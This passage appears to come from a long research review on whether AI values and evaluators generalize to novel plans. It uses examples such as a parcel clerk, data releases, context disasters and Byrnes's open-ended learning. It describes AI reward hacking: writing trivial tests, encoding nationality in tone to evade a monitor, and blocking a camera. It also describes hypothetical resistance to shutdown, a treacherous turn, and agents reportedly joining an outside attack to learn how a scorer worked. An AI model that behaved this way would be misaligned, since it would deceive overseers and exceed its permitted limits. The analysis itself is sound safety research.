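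Two other projects made the reward more reliable instead of holding the policy closer to the base model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) confirms that a KL penalty helps a great deal with an ordinary reward model. With a reward model trained to give low scores when uncertain, the penalty became unnecessary, and the policy performed well despite a large KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. This beat a KL penalty on human-preference training and on mathematics, whether marked by rules or by another model.

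These results suggest that KL divergence is a poor proxy for harm, since a policy far from the base model can be good and one close to it can cheat. None of the experiments tests the theorem's condition, an event the imitator has never seen. A direct test could train base models on increasing amounts of data about a person in an invented world who never takes a certain action, then show each model a symbol absent from that data. Researchers would measure how many nats of KL divergence RL needs to make the model take that action reliably, with and without the symbol. If the theorem applies to neural networks, the required divergence should grow with the amount of training data when the symbol is absent and stay nearly flat when it is present.

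## Whether learned values cover new plans made of familiar steps

If a KL penalty can't reliably keep a model's behaviour close to people's, developers depend more heavily on the model's learned values. The model learned those values from examples that didn't include the new plan. But many new plans, like the clerk's packing algorithm, combine familiar steps, and values that cover each step might also cover the combination.

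### Why judging may be easier than doing

*Sharp left turn discourse* illustrates the optimistic case with a super-plague, which its writer firmly opposes making despite not knowing how. People can have preferences about outcomes that nobody knows how to bring about, so an AI that learned those preferences could apply them to plans its trainers could never have devised.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, gives five reasons to expect the ability to judge outcomes to carry over to new situations better than the ability to bring them about:

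1. Reward models are cheap. Developers often make one by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model.
2. A judge can be cautious and treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad. A planner has to explore uncertain options to find out what works.
3. Checking is generally easier than finding, as with mathematical proofs.
4. People seldom mistake bad outcomes for good ones. Most of their problems come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it.
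5. Young children know what they like, even in situations new to them, long before they can steer events.

Reward models take few resources to train, which suggests that large models already represent what people like in a form that a small added component can read. This doesn't show that the component's judgments stay accurate on unfamiliar answers. By default, reward models tend to favour text that resembles the internet over answers that follow instructions, and this shows only when the test data differ from the training data.

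Some outputs are easier to check than others. A computer can confirm that 512 points form a cap set by testing every pair. To confirm that a plan harms nobody, a judge would have to rule out harm from every possible interaction among its steps. A plan with 20 steps has 190 pairs of steps and more than a million combinations of two or more.

The value of a plan can be written as

V(plan) = Σ P(o | plan) · U(o),

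where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, U(o) is how good an outcome is, and P(o | plan) is the chance that the plan leads to it. Millidge's reasons mostly concern U. The super-plague is an easy case because its name already describes the outcome. Someone who saw only a list of laboratory orders would first have to work out what they were for, which requires P.

A capable planner should be good at estimating P for the outcomes its goal depends on. The clerk's model has to predict how parcels will fit into a van, but it can produce an excellent algorithm without predicting when the clinic will get its medicines. In that case, its values may not affect the algorithm, even if they are sound.

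Millidge cautions that a reward model may have weaknesses, which a much more powerful policy can find if it optimizes directly against the reward model without restraint. He considers this gap in power typical of current systems. He also says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent.

### Two anonymous data releases

The clerk's company now wants even better algorithms, and the model proposes a public contest. The company will publish a year of delivery records listing each patient's street, with a code in place of the name. To help contestants predict demand, the clinic will publish the same codes with each patient's year of birth, sex and diagnosis.

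Assume that the town has 40,000 people, spread evenly over 400 streets and 80 years of birth, with equal numbers of men and women.

| Published records | Details given with each code | People in the town who fit them |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery records | Street | 100 |
| Clinic records | Year of birth, sex, diagnosis | 250 |
| Both, joined by the code | All of these | The patient and, on average, 0.6 others |

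In either release alone, each patient's record fits at least 100 people. When someone joins the two releases, about 54% of patients are the only person in town who fits their record. A neighbour who knows such a patient's year of birth can then look up the diagnosis.

Let a be 1 if the company publishes its records and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the clinic. The value of the plan is

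V(a, b) = v₁a + v₂b + c·ab.

The last part is the interaction term, which matters only if both releases happen. If releasing the delivery records is worth 2, releasing the clinic records is worth 1, and the interaction is worth −50, the whole plan is worth −47. A judge that only adds up the values of the steps rates it at +3.

More training on single steps cannot correct this. Suppose the judge scores a plan as w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are learned. If every training example contains only one release, ab is always 0, so w₃ never affects the judge's error. Its gradient is therefore zero, and it keeps its starting value however many examples are added. A judge that starts with w₃ = 0 rates the contest at +3 whether the true interaction is −50, 0 or +50.

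Three replies each help to some extent. The first is that a language model already has relevant knowledge from pretraining. Privacy researchers have written about joining datasets for decades, so a current model would probably notice the problem if it saw both releases together. Pretraining supplies the missing term in this case, but it can't do so for an interaction that nobody has described.

Developers could also train the judge on combinations. With 1,000 kinds of step, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, far too many for people to rate. People may not need to rate every combination, because some harmful ones follow a general rule. For example, a judge that learns that records with a shared code can be joined covers many pairs at once. This approach works only to the extent that harmful interactions follow rules the judge can learn from a sample.

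The third reply is to judge each step in the light of the earlier ones. The value of any plan is the sum of the changes that its steps make:

V(s₁, …, sₙ) = Σ [V(s₁, …, sᵢ) − V(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)].

Publishing the delivery records adds 2 to the total. Publishing the clinic records after that lowers the total by 49, from 2 to −47, so a judge that remembers the first release can reject the second. But the judge must now be right about a familiar step in an unfamiliar context. As with hard braking on an empty motorway, the combination of action and situation is new.

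### When training rewards the combination

In the contest, the harm is an accident, but RL can also lead a model to a harmful combination because the combination earns reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied what they call multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, a model earns a high total reward with a strategy its developers would not want, and at least two of the strategy's steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that reward.

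In ordinary RL, a step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward of 1 for correct tests, whether they are thorough or easy, and a second reward equal to the fraction of the tests its program passes. If the program would pass 60% of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones, the total rewards are 1.6 and 2.0, so training favours easy tests.

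MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on, made without seeing what actually happens. In the example, both kinds of test earn 1, so training has no reason to prefer the easy ones. The overseer doesn't need to know that easy tests are a trick.

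The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and both methods received the same rewards.

| Setting | Intended behaviour | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write ten good tests, then a program that solves the problem | Write correct but trivial tests that a bad program can pass |
| Loan decisions | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hide the nationality in the rewritten text |
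| Moving boxes on a grid | Push one box into a hole, which ends the episode when a camera sees it | Block the camera with a box, then push in both boxes |

In the programming task, the model trained with ordinary RL learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

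The researchers built the loan data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The model trained with ordinary RL almost never incurred this penalty, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote favourably of a low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the margin was extremely low. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

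The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and Gemini still hid the information. They think Gemini was already inclined not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during RL.

On the grid, each box added 1 to the reward and each move subtracted 0.01, so a second box raised the total if it took fewer than 100 extra moves. The agent blocked the camera when it was trained to look far enough ahead, but not under MONA. Random errors in the approval made the task harder to complete, though an agent trained to look a few more steps ahead could still succeed without the hack.

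The result depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and measuring how well it did. The model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and the hack returned. They expect a similar problem if the overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and push the approval up, without anyone telling the overseer why.

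A considerable drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only strategies whose steps look useful to the overseer, so it misses good strategies that people don't understand. The researchers say AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to get with MONA. They don't recommend it for current systems because they think developers can still find and fix those systems' hacks. MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as a program that lists the expected test answers, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to assess.

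MONA would not necessarily stop the data contest either. It removes the incentive to choose a step for the reward a later step will bring, but the harm still occurs if an overseer approves both releases because each looks useful. The experiments were also small. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

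### What unseen combinations require of a model

Language models can often combine familiar steps in ways their training data lack. This supports the optimistic view that learned values will cover new plans, since a model that can combine steps has at least some grasp of what they do together. But in Yuan and colleagues' string experiments, the model learned to chain functions only after reinforcement learning on pairs of them.

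A model that judges plans may similarly need training on combinations of steps. If it is trained only on whether single steps are acceptable, it may not learn to look for interactions between steps, even if it knows enough to find them. Training on a modest number of rated pairs of steps might then help it judge longer plans too. This is an extrapolation, because the string experiments measured whether a model could compute a right answer, not whether it would notice a harm.

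Researchers could use an invented world to test whether learned values cover new plans made of familiar steps. They would make certain symbols harmless alone but harmful together, according to a hidden rule. They would train one judge on single symbols and another on single symbols plus a tenth of the pairs, then test both on the remaining pairs and on triples. If only the second judge did well, it would have learned the rule from the pairs. If neither did, rating more combinations of the same kind would probably be a poor way to cover new plans.

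### Searching for the plan with the highest grade

The clerk's model might propose the data contest by chance. A system that deliberately searches for highly rated plans is more likely to choose a plan whose harm its judge has missed. In one design, an actor proposes plans and tries to find the one that a grader scores highest.

The main argument against this design is that it gives the actor the wrong aim. Suppose a schoolchild wants her mother to think she is working hard, instead of wanting to work hard. She gains whenever she misleads her mother, so she has a reason to look for ways to do it. An actor that aims for high grades has the same incentive. If the grader overlooks interactions between steps, a plan with a harmful interaction that raises the grade is the kind of plan the actor is looking for.

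The danger grows with the number of plans searched. Suppose that one proposed plan in a million has a hidden harm and that the grader always rates such plans above honest ones. A system that chooses among three plans will pick a harmful one about three times in a million, while one that chooses among ten million will do so more than 99.99% of the time. Best-of-n sampling is a mild form of this search.

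The objection doesn't apply to every use of grades. During RL, scores shape what a model tends to do, but the trained model need not have high scores as a goal. It might have learned to work hard, like the first child.

The best reply is that instilling the right aim directly is no easier. A child trained to value hard work might instead come to value difficult challenges, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse grades. An AI meant to value diamonds might come to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers once mistook a picture for the real thing. Developers have to evaluate behaviour to instil any aim, so the grader's mistakes can get into the model's values during training. The grader also doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor can't find its errors.

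The critics answer that an agent with slightly wrong values is at least not looking for the errors in those values, whereas an actor that aims at high grades is looking for its grader's errors. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to run an enormous search against a learned grader. The argument is weaker for agents that consider only a few plans, because their safety depends on the process that suggests those plans, and training produces that process too.

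### Choosing which features of a plan matter

A judge has to decide what kind of case it faces before it can apply its values. Research on value generalization, the extension of values to cases nobody has met, suggests that people handle such cases in three stages. They notice that the case doesn't fit their usual categories, find the features that matter, and then reason about what to do. On this view, language models are good at the reasoning but unreliable at the first two stages.

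Plato is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Anyone who saw it knew that the definition had failed. In an informal test in 2026, someone told Claude Fable 5 that Diogenes was gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was human and did not ask whether he might be a chicken. The description fit a chicken but left out the detail that would have identified it as one.

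The data contest has the same weakness. The phrase "two anonymized datasets" describes each release fairly but omits the shared code. A model that plans in such phrases could reason carefully about privacy and still approve the plan.

When a model learns ordinary facts using poorly chosen concepts, its failed predictions reveal the problem, but nothing similar corrects its values. A model could predict events perfectly well without the concept of a person, but it could not care about people without it. Supporters of this research therefore want to build in, from the start, a method for extending values to new cases, so that a model will stop or ask when a case doesn't fit. They concede that the same methods would probably make AI systems more capable in general.

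Critics reply that the chicken test is unfair because the people around Diogenes saw the bird, while the model had only a sentence, which would probably have fooled a person too. Given the full records, a model might notice the shared code at once. One informal prompt is weak evidence about what models can do. It is more useful as a warning about summaries, since a model planning a long task often works from short descriptions it wrote itself.

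### Whether simplicity favours good values

A judge may also have learned the wrong rule from examples that it handles perfectly. Two rules might explain a set of approved and rejected data releases:

- Remove the names before publishing.
- Don't let anyone find out a patient's diagnosis.

If every example is a single release, the two rules can agree on all of them and differ only in cases such as the contest. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized model of learning, the rule about names starts with 1,024 times the weight of the other rule if it is 10 bits shorter, and examples on which the two rules agree don't change that ratio.

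More generally, according to a 2026 argument, simplicity favours competence more than it favours good values. Nearly every training task rewards skill, even when the task is flawed, because a model that learns to get around a faulty test still gets better at solving problems. But if the examples meant to teach good conduct contain mistakes, the model learns the mistakes. For instance, if raters prefer flattery, a model may come to value seeming nice and making users dependent on it.

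Models also tend to correct errors in their own competence. Suppose a model has learned to wrongly expect answers to logarithm problems to start with the digit 2. When it uses such an answer to model a bridge in a storm, the results stop making sense, and it can trace the error. A model that likes making people dependent encounters no comparable failure. It may notice this desire and reflect on it, but it will judge it by the values it already has.

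One reply, from a commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse*, starts from the evolution analogy and argues that goals generalize well when a system holds them as concepts and badly when they depend on simple signals. Natural selection had to work with signals such as sweetness, because a genome has too little room to describe an abstract goal. A language model already has a concept of medical privacy from pretraining. Training may only need to connect the model's behaviour to that concept, which could take fewer bits than learning a new rule about names. A bias toward simplicity would then favour the better rule, the one based on privacy.

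This reply is plausible for concepts as widely discussed as privacy, but it doesn't ensure that training will make the connection. The same commenter suggests stating an AI's goals in natural language, but has become less optimistic about relying on prompts for this as more of a model's abilities come from further training. Developers can help by adding examples in which the two rules give different answers, such as pairs of releases with a shared code, but only for combinations they have thought of. A capable model may be the first to produce the combination that matters.

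## New options as a distribution shift that a system makes for itself

Developers can't write training examples for an option that their model will be the first to find. When the model finds one, the request and the model's learned values may be unchanged, but it can now choose something that it couldn't choose before. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the harmful version of this a context disaster. A system works well while it is weak or confined, then does damage with the same goals once it becomes smarter or gets more freedom to act.

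### How one more option changes the choice

Suppose the clerk's company asks its model to get more parcels delivered on time. Training has left the model inclined to favour whichever plan gives the highest percentage of parcels recorded as on time. At first it has three plans to choose from, and then it generates a fourth.

| Plan | Recorded as on time (the model's score) | Delivered by the date first promised |
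|---|---|---|
| Keep the current routes | 82% | 82% |
| Reorder the stops | 88% | 88% |
| Add a second loading shift | 93% | 93% |
| New: move the promised date whenever a parcel is running late | 100% | 71% |

Among the first three plans, the model picks the second loading shift, which is also the best one for customers. When the last row is added, it picks that plan instead, which is the worst for customers because drivers no longer have a reason to hurry. The request, the model's values and the first three scores have not changed. Testers who offered only the first three plans would have seen the model choose what the company wanted, however often they repeated the test.

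*Context disaster*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, tells a similar story about an AI trained to make people smile. While the AI can do very little, its only way to produce smiles is to do its assigned tasks well. Once it controls some simple robots, it learns to tickle people. The programmers block that, but the AI later works out that heroin would make people happier still, by its definition of happiness. The correction stopped the tickling without removing the tendency behind it. Similarly, if the company forbade the model to move promised dates, the model might start refusing parcels for remote addresses.

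The page also states the idea semi-formally. Let U be the system's values and V people's values, with V = 0 for the outcome in which nobody runs the system. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of plans available at first and Π₂ the wider set available later. A context disaster of this kind happens when

V(best plan in Π₁ according to U) > 0, but V(best plan in Π₂ according to U) < 0.

If the current routes count as zero in the parcel example, the first value is +11 and the second is −11.

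In a different kind of context disaster, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn, the system knows early that its later plans will be bad by people's standards, and it behaves well until nobody can stop it. The legal scholar John Danaher had objected that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is friendly. Yudkowsky replied with the example of someone who may be a con artist and is about to handle a billion-dollar payment. Asking him for five-dollar bills the day before would not help, because an honest person and a con artist would both hand them over. But this reply applies only to a system that models its testers and plans around them, whereas the parcel model would pass the same tests without hiding anything.

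Having more plans to choose from can improve the outcome even when the system scores them imperfectly. If the true values of plans and the errors in their scores are independent and follow the same bell curve, the best-scoring of ten plans has, on average, a true value about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean and an error just as large. With a million plans, both rise to about 3.4. The system overrates its chosen plan by more, but the plan is also better. A context disaster requires a new kind of option, for which the score no longer tracks what people want.

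Systems can also change their situation without finding any new options. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a distribution shift caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. One of its examples is a content recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve by learning what its users like, but it could also do so by making them more predictable. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and warns that a change to the algorithm or the training can reveal it.

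### Why the world corrects beliefs but not goals

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect context disasters because they think that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning the match between a system's goals and what its developers intended. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals. The parcel model correctly predicts that moving the promised dates will raise the recorded percentage, so no failed prediction shows that it has the wrong goal.

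Soares compares general competence to an attractor well, a low point that a system slides into from many starting positions. Many different training tasks push a system towards the same accurate and useful ways of thinking. Those ways of thinking work for almost any goal, so they don't determine which goal the system has, and Soares sees no comparable pull towards the goal the developers intended.

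He illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its researchers train a system in video games to pursue the objectives they describe, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to avoid stripping the landscape of resources. The training works, and they conclude that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities grow far beyond its training. It still judges accurately how likely bad situations are, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down, because a system that is off cannot achieve its other goals.

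Soares considers a language model's good answers to moral questions weak evidence against this, because he expects systems to improve on such measures before the failure. He concedes that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. His view is difficult to test because it predicts good behaviour up to the moment of failure, although he says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

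The contrast between beliefs and goals is also less sharp than Yudkowsky makes it. Customers would complain about late parcels, and the company would change the model or its instructions. But this correction depends on people who notice the bad conduct and can still act. It is slower than the correction from a failed prediction, and a system that models people well may be able to avoid it.

Millidge argues that outcomes are easier to judge than to bring about, which suggests the opposite conclusion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the two sides differ partly in how closely they assume people will supervise AI systems.

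### Byrnes's account of open-ended learning

In *Sharp left turn discourse*, which he wrote in 2025, Byrnes asks how people came to know so much more than their ancestors did 100,000 years ago with basically the same brains. He identifies three ingredients:

1. **Generation.** Someone produces new ideas.
2. **Selection.** Someone keeps the ideas that are true or useful and drops the rest.
3. **Open-ended accumulation.** New ideas build on the ones that survived.

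A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without receiving any new data. They would have selected ideas using what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Selection can also use outside evidence, such as an experiment or a proof checker. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, while most human progress uses both.

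An AI with all three ingredients could go far beyond existing knowledge, and every discovery would add to its options. Its competence should carry over, because the same methods of finding things out work in both seventeenth-century physics and modern biotechnology. Byrnes sees no similar reason for its goals to carry over.

He doubts that evolution is a close analogy for AI training, so he tells a different story. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and a set of drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in the Africa of that time, and it works. Ev then leaves people alone until 2025. When she returns, they are playing video games, and some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. People are also taking Ozempic, a drug that reduces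 appetite, because they disliked the hunger she had given them.

In this story, Ev corresponds to AI programmers, and a human lifetime to an AI's training. This answers part of Quintin Pope's objection that modern humans are new systems trained on modern data. The modern data came from people's own inventions, and Ev had to choose the drives before those inventions existed.

Ev has designed other creatures, and sometimes comes back to find them behaving strangely. Usually the cause is an exogenous shift, one from outside, such as a colder climate or the arrival of another species. Less often it is a self-generated shift, as when a burrowing animal slowly changes the soil it lives in. No other creature has changed its own situation as fast or as drastically as humans have.

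The story shows that a designer can be surprised, but not that the outcome is bad. People still have children, and humanity has not died out. Byrnes thinks it is pointless to ask whether Ev would be pleased, since a storyteller can give her any of several purposes that would have led to the same design. Unlike Ev, programmers can watch what their systems do and step in. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a considerable difference, but he doubts that people will keep up with every round of discovery once AI systems can manage without them.

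### Whether the concession still holds

Byrnes conceded that, when he wrote, no publicly available AI model had all three ingredients to any significant degree. Language models could judge whether an idea made sense, but they could build on those judgements only within their context window (the text a model can read at one time) or through further training by their developers. People, by contrast, can permanently drop a belief they find to be mistaken, and scientists can remove an error from the next textbook.

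The AI-made proofs of 2026 cast doubt on this concession. The agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could build on what others in their group had found. The computer check came afterwards, so the agents must have chosen which ideas to pursue largely by their own judgement. AI systems therefore seem to have had all three ingredients for the length of one mathematics project, although OpenAI's staff helped by passing insights between groups.

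It is unclear how much it matters that the agents' parameters stayed fixed. Byrnes himself stresses that human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years and that knowledge accumulated anyway, much of it in books and institutions. Files that agents write for later agents could serve the same purpose. Byrnes has since pointed out that a model that trains on its own conclusions may lock in its mistakes, reason from them and become less reliable over time.

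Some people in the industry expected continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, to be solved soon. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had evidence that the problem is less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck that would last for years. These forecasts do not show what today's models can do.

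The concession looks sounder outside fields with a strict checker, as the two rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' test suggest. So it probably no longer holds for long projects in mathematics, but it still roughly holds for lasting, self-directed learning in business, law or philosophy.

Even without such learning, agents can reach options that their developers did not mean to give them. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents under test had joined an attack in July on an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. This shows that agents' own actions can take them outside the situation their developers prepared for them, as happens when the parcel model finds a fourth plan. It doesn't show that their goals changed, since an interest in the score could explain all of their behaviour. It is also poor evidence of open-ended learning,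 because the test measured hacking skills, which the agents already had.

### A judge better than the generator

Pope replies that a system can teach itself in a field only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. If it is, it can write many answers, score them and train on the best.

A small calculation shows why the gap is essential. Say that 10% of a model's answers are good, and that its judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Among the accepted answers, the share of good ones is

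(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%.

If the model learns to produce answers like the accepted ones, and the judge stays equally reliable, the share of good answers rises to 64% after the next round and 88% after the round after that. If the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, the share stays at 10% in every round. In practice, the judge is likely to become less reliable, because the bad answers that remain are the ones that got past it.

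In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that if competence in a new domain requires data from it, self-improvement should not suddenly spread to every field at once. He still takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could progress rapidly by doing AI research or by seeking out their own training data. He considers the data route riskier, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture, and repeated training on its own choices could carry the model away from human values. He thinks the risk is manageable and that researchers can measure some of it now by combining an alignment technique with a recent capabilities advance and checking whether the technique still works. He lists eight techniques and eleven advances, which gives 88 pairs to test.

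Byrnes agrees that the gap matters but thinks Pope underrates judgement. People who spend years thinking about mathematics get better at telling which ideas are promising, even without a proof checker. Someone with good judgement can also learn a lot from published data that others have analysed poorly. The number of new experiments an AI runs would therefore be a poor measure of how far it has moved beyond human knowledge.

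Pope's condition also applies to values. A system could keep its conduct in line with its values as its options multiply if it were better at judging plans than at choosing them. Millidge's argument implies that systems are better at judging, while Yudkowsky's implies that nothing would keep their judgement accurate on new kinds of plan. In the parcel example, plans are judged by the recorded percentage, so training the model on the highest-scoring plans would make it move promised dates more often.

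### Gradual progress and sudden choices

Others accept that new options will appear but expect them to appear slowly enough for developers to adapt. A commenter on Byrnes's essay cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the compute needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. If accuracy means one divided by the error rate, halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Each generation of models should then be only a little more capable than the last, and developers can correct what they find missing before training the next.

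Byrnes answers that scaling and open-ended learning are separate kinds of progress. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without larger brains, and a model that could learn for itself might similarly improve without more compute in pretraining. He still expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, but thinks people will waste that time.

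Smooth progress in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Return to the fourth plan and assume that moving the promised dates doesn't always work. If it works, the recorded percentage is 100%, and if it fails, the records end up in a mess and the figure is 60%. A model that succeeds with probability q expects a score of

60 + 40q.

This beats the 93% from a second loading shift once q is above 0.825. A model that would succeed 82% of the time adds the loading shift, while one that would succeed 83% of the time moves the dates. The two models are almost equally capable, but the earlier one's behavior gives no warning of the later one's.

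Yudkowsky thinks that the most dangerous options have this property. An AI can seriously evaluate a plan to overpower its developers only when the plan might work, and by then a mistake may be impossible to correct. Developers could train against the behaviour beforehand in a harmless imitation of the situation, but he expects this to produce only a patch that would break in a much more intelligent system. There is little direct evidence for or against that prediction. Gradual progress still helps in ordinary cases like the parcel plan, because testers could offer each model plans slightly beyond its own ability. For instance, they could tell it that moving the dates will certainly work, and so find the change in its choice one generation early.

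### From odd behaviour to catastrophic behaviour

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, accepts that AI systems may well have strange motivations. But in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself, he argued that human extinction doesn't follow. A strange system will behave oddly on some unfamiliar inputs. To conclude that it will cause a catastrophe, one also has to show that it will behave oddly on the inputs that matter, and that this odd behaviour will involve seeking power. He thinks the book by Yudkowsky and Soares skips both steps.

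Carlsmith gives the example of image classifiers. An attacker can alter a picture of a gorilla, in ways a person would hardly notice, so that a classifier labels it a school bus. Classifiers don't see as people do, yet they handle most ordinary new pictures well, and Carlsmith thinks alignment might turn out like that. He suspects that the pessimists have in mind an AI with unlimited power, for which any flaw in its values would eventually matter. He has not seen an equally strong argument that small flaws are fatal in an AI that follows instructions and accepts correction. Although models have cheated and occasionally schemed, he had not yet seen a model reason that its values were alien to humanity's and that it should therefore take over.

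Much depends on how a system comes across unfamiliar inputs. A classifier doesn't seek out pictures that it will get wrong, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan does something similar, because it favours plans that it overrates. Carlsmith concedes that intense search is a reason for worry, but he puts some hope in refusals that rule out certain actions whatever their score. For example, the parcel model could have a rule against falsifying records. But if it regards a new promised date as an update, the rule doesn't apply and the search still finds the plan. Carlsmith recognizes this problem and says that the rules have to cover enough of the neighbouring actions, though he doesn't think it's clear that this is very hard.

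Carlsmith also proposes separating new options from new abilities. Developers would first test a model thoroughly at a fixed level of capability, and only then give it more freedom to act. He compares this to getting to know someone well before giving them an important job, and not giving them a mind-altering drug on the day they start. The separation would remove one source of surprise, although a model of fixed ability can still invent new plans after release. He accepts that the evidence would carry over less well if AI research produced a fundamentally different kind of system, or if a model were deliberately deceiving its testers.

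### Whether the shift is only a symptom

Some researchers object to describing any of this as distribution shift. They argue that the danger comes from a system's growing ability to think and plan, and that the change in its situation is a consequence. Humans became dangerous to other species because of skills that developed in their ancestral environment, which they then used to change that environment. Blaming distribution shift would be like blaming this danger on the fact that people now live in different places. The label also risks becoming meaningless, because any disaster that never happened in training counts as a distribution shift by definition.

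This is a fair criticism of the label as an explanation, since saying that the parcel model met a new situation does not explain why it chose badly. It chose badly because its values had always favoured recorded percentages, and it became able to think of a plan for which this made a difference.

But a system can get new options without becoming more intelligent. Ev's burrowing animals alter their soil without getting any smarter, and a recommender system can change its users while its parameters stay the same. An unchanged model also gets new options when its owner connects it to a bank account. A company therefore needs new safety tests when it gives an old model a new tool or lets it work for a week on files that earlier copies have written, as well as when it replaces the model.

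## Whether familiar tests of success can judge novel work

The clerk's company can judge the new packing algorithm without understanding it, by loading the vans and counting the parcels as it would with any other method. Similarly, mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, programmers whether code gives the right answers, and doctors whether a patient recovered. Move 37 surprised the commentators, but nobody needed to understand it to see that AlphaGo won the game. If people can judge new work by familiar tests, they could let a model produce strange things, keep those that pass and train the model on the results.

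Checking an answer can also take far less work than producing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of Sudoku puzzles and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which anyone can quickly check.

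### The output becomes the evaluator's input

An evaluator takes a request and a model's answer as input and returns a score. If the model answers a familiar request with an unpublished algorithm, the evaluator can therefore face an unfamiliar case. The distribution shift then occurs in the evaluator's input, even though the prompt caused none for the model.

Old tests also have predictable gaps, because people write tests for the mistakes they have seen. If every earlier packing algorithm kept the order of deliveries the same, nobody needed to test when the clinic gets its medicines. An algorithm that changes the order can then pass every test even if the medicines arrive late.

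How much this matters depends on how the evaluator judges work. Some evaluators apply a fixed rule that covers every possible input, while others learned from examples and must extrapolate to inputs unlike those examples.

### Proof checkers and test suites

The proof checker Lean applies the same small set of logical rules to every proof, so it can check one that uses a new method just as it checks one from a textbook.

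People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the harmless-looking claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is false when n is 0. A careless translation of a famous conjecture could have a trivial counterexample of this kind, and a system searching for any disproof Lean accepts would probably find it. A formal statement can also include an assumption that nothing satisfies. Lean will accept a proof that every whole number strictly between 2 and 3 has any given property, because there are no such numbers.

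This burden does not grow much with the novelty of the proof, because the reader only has to understand the statement and its definitions, which may take a page, and can ignore thousands of lines of argument. For an old conjecture, experts can agree on the formal version before any model sees it. They can't do this if the model also proposes the theorem, perhaps with its own definitions. Even a faithful statement may leave out what people cared about, as the dispute over the outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem illustrates.

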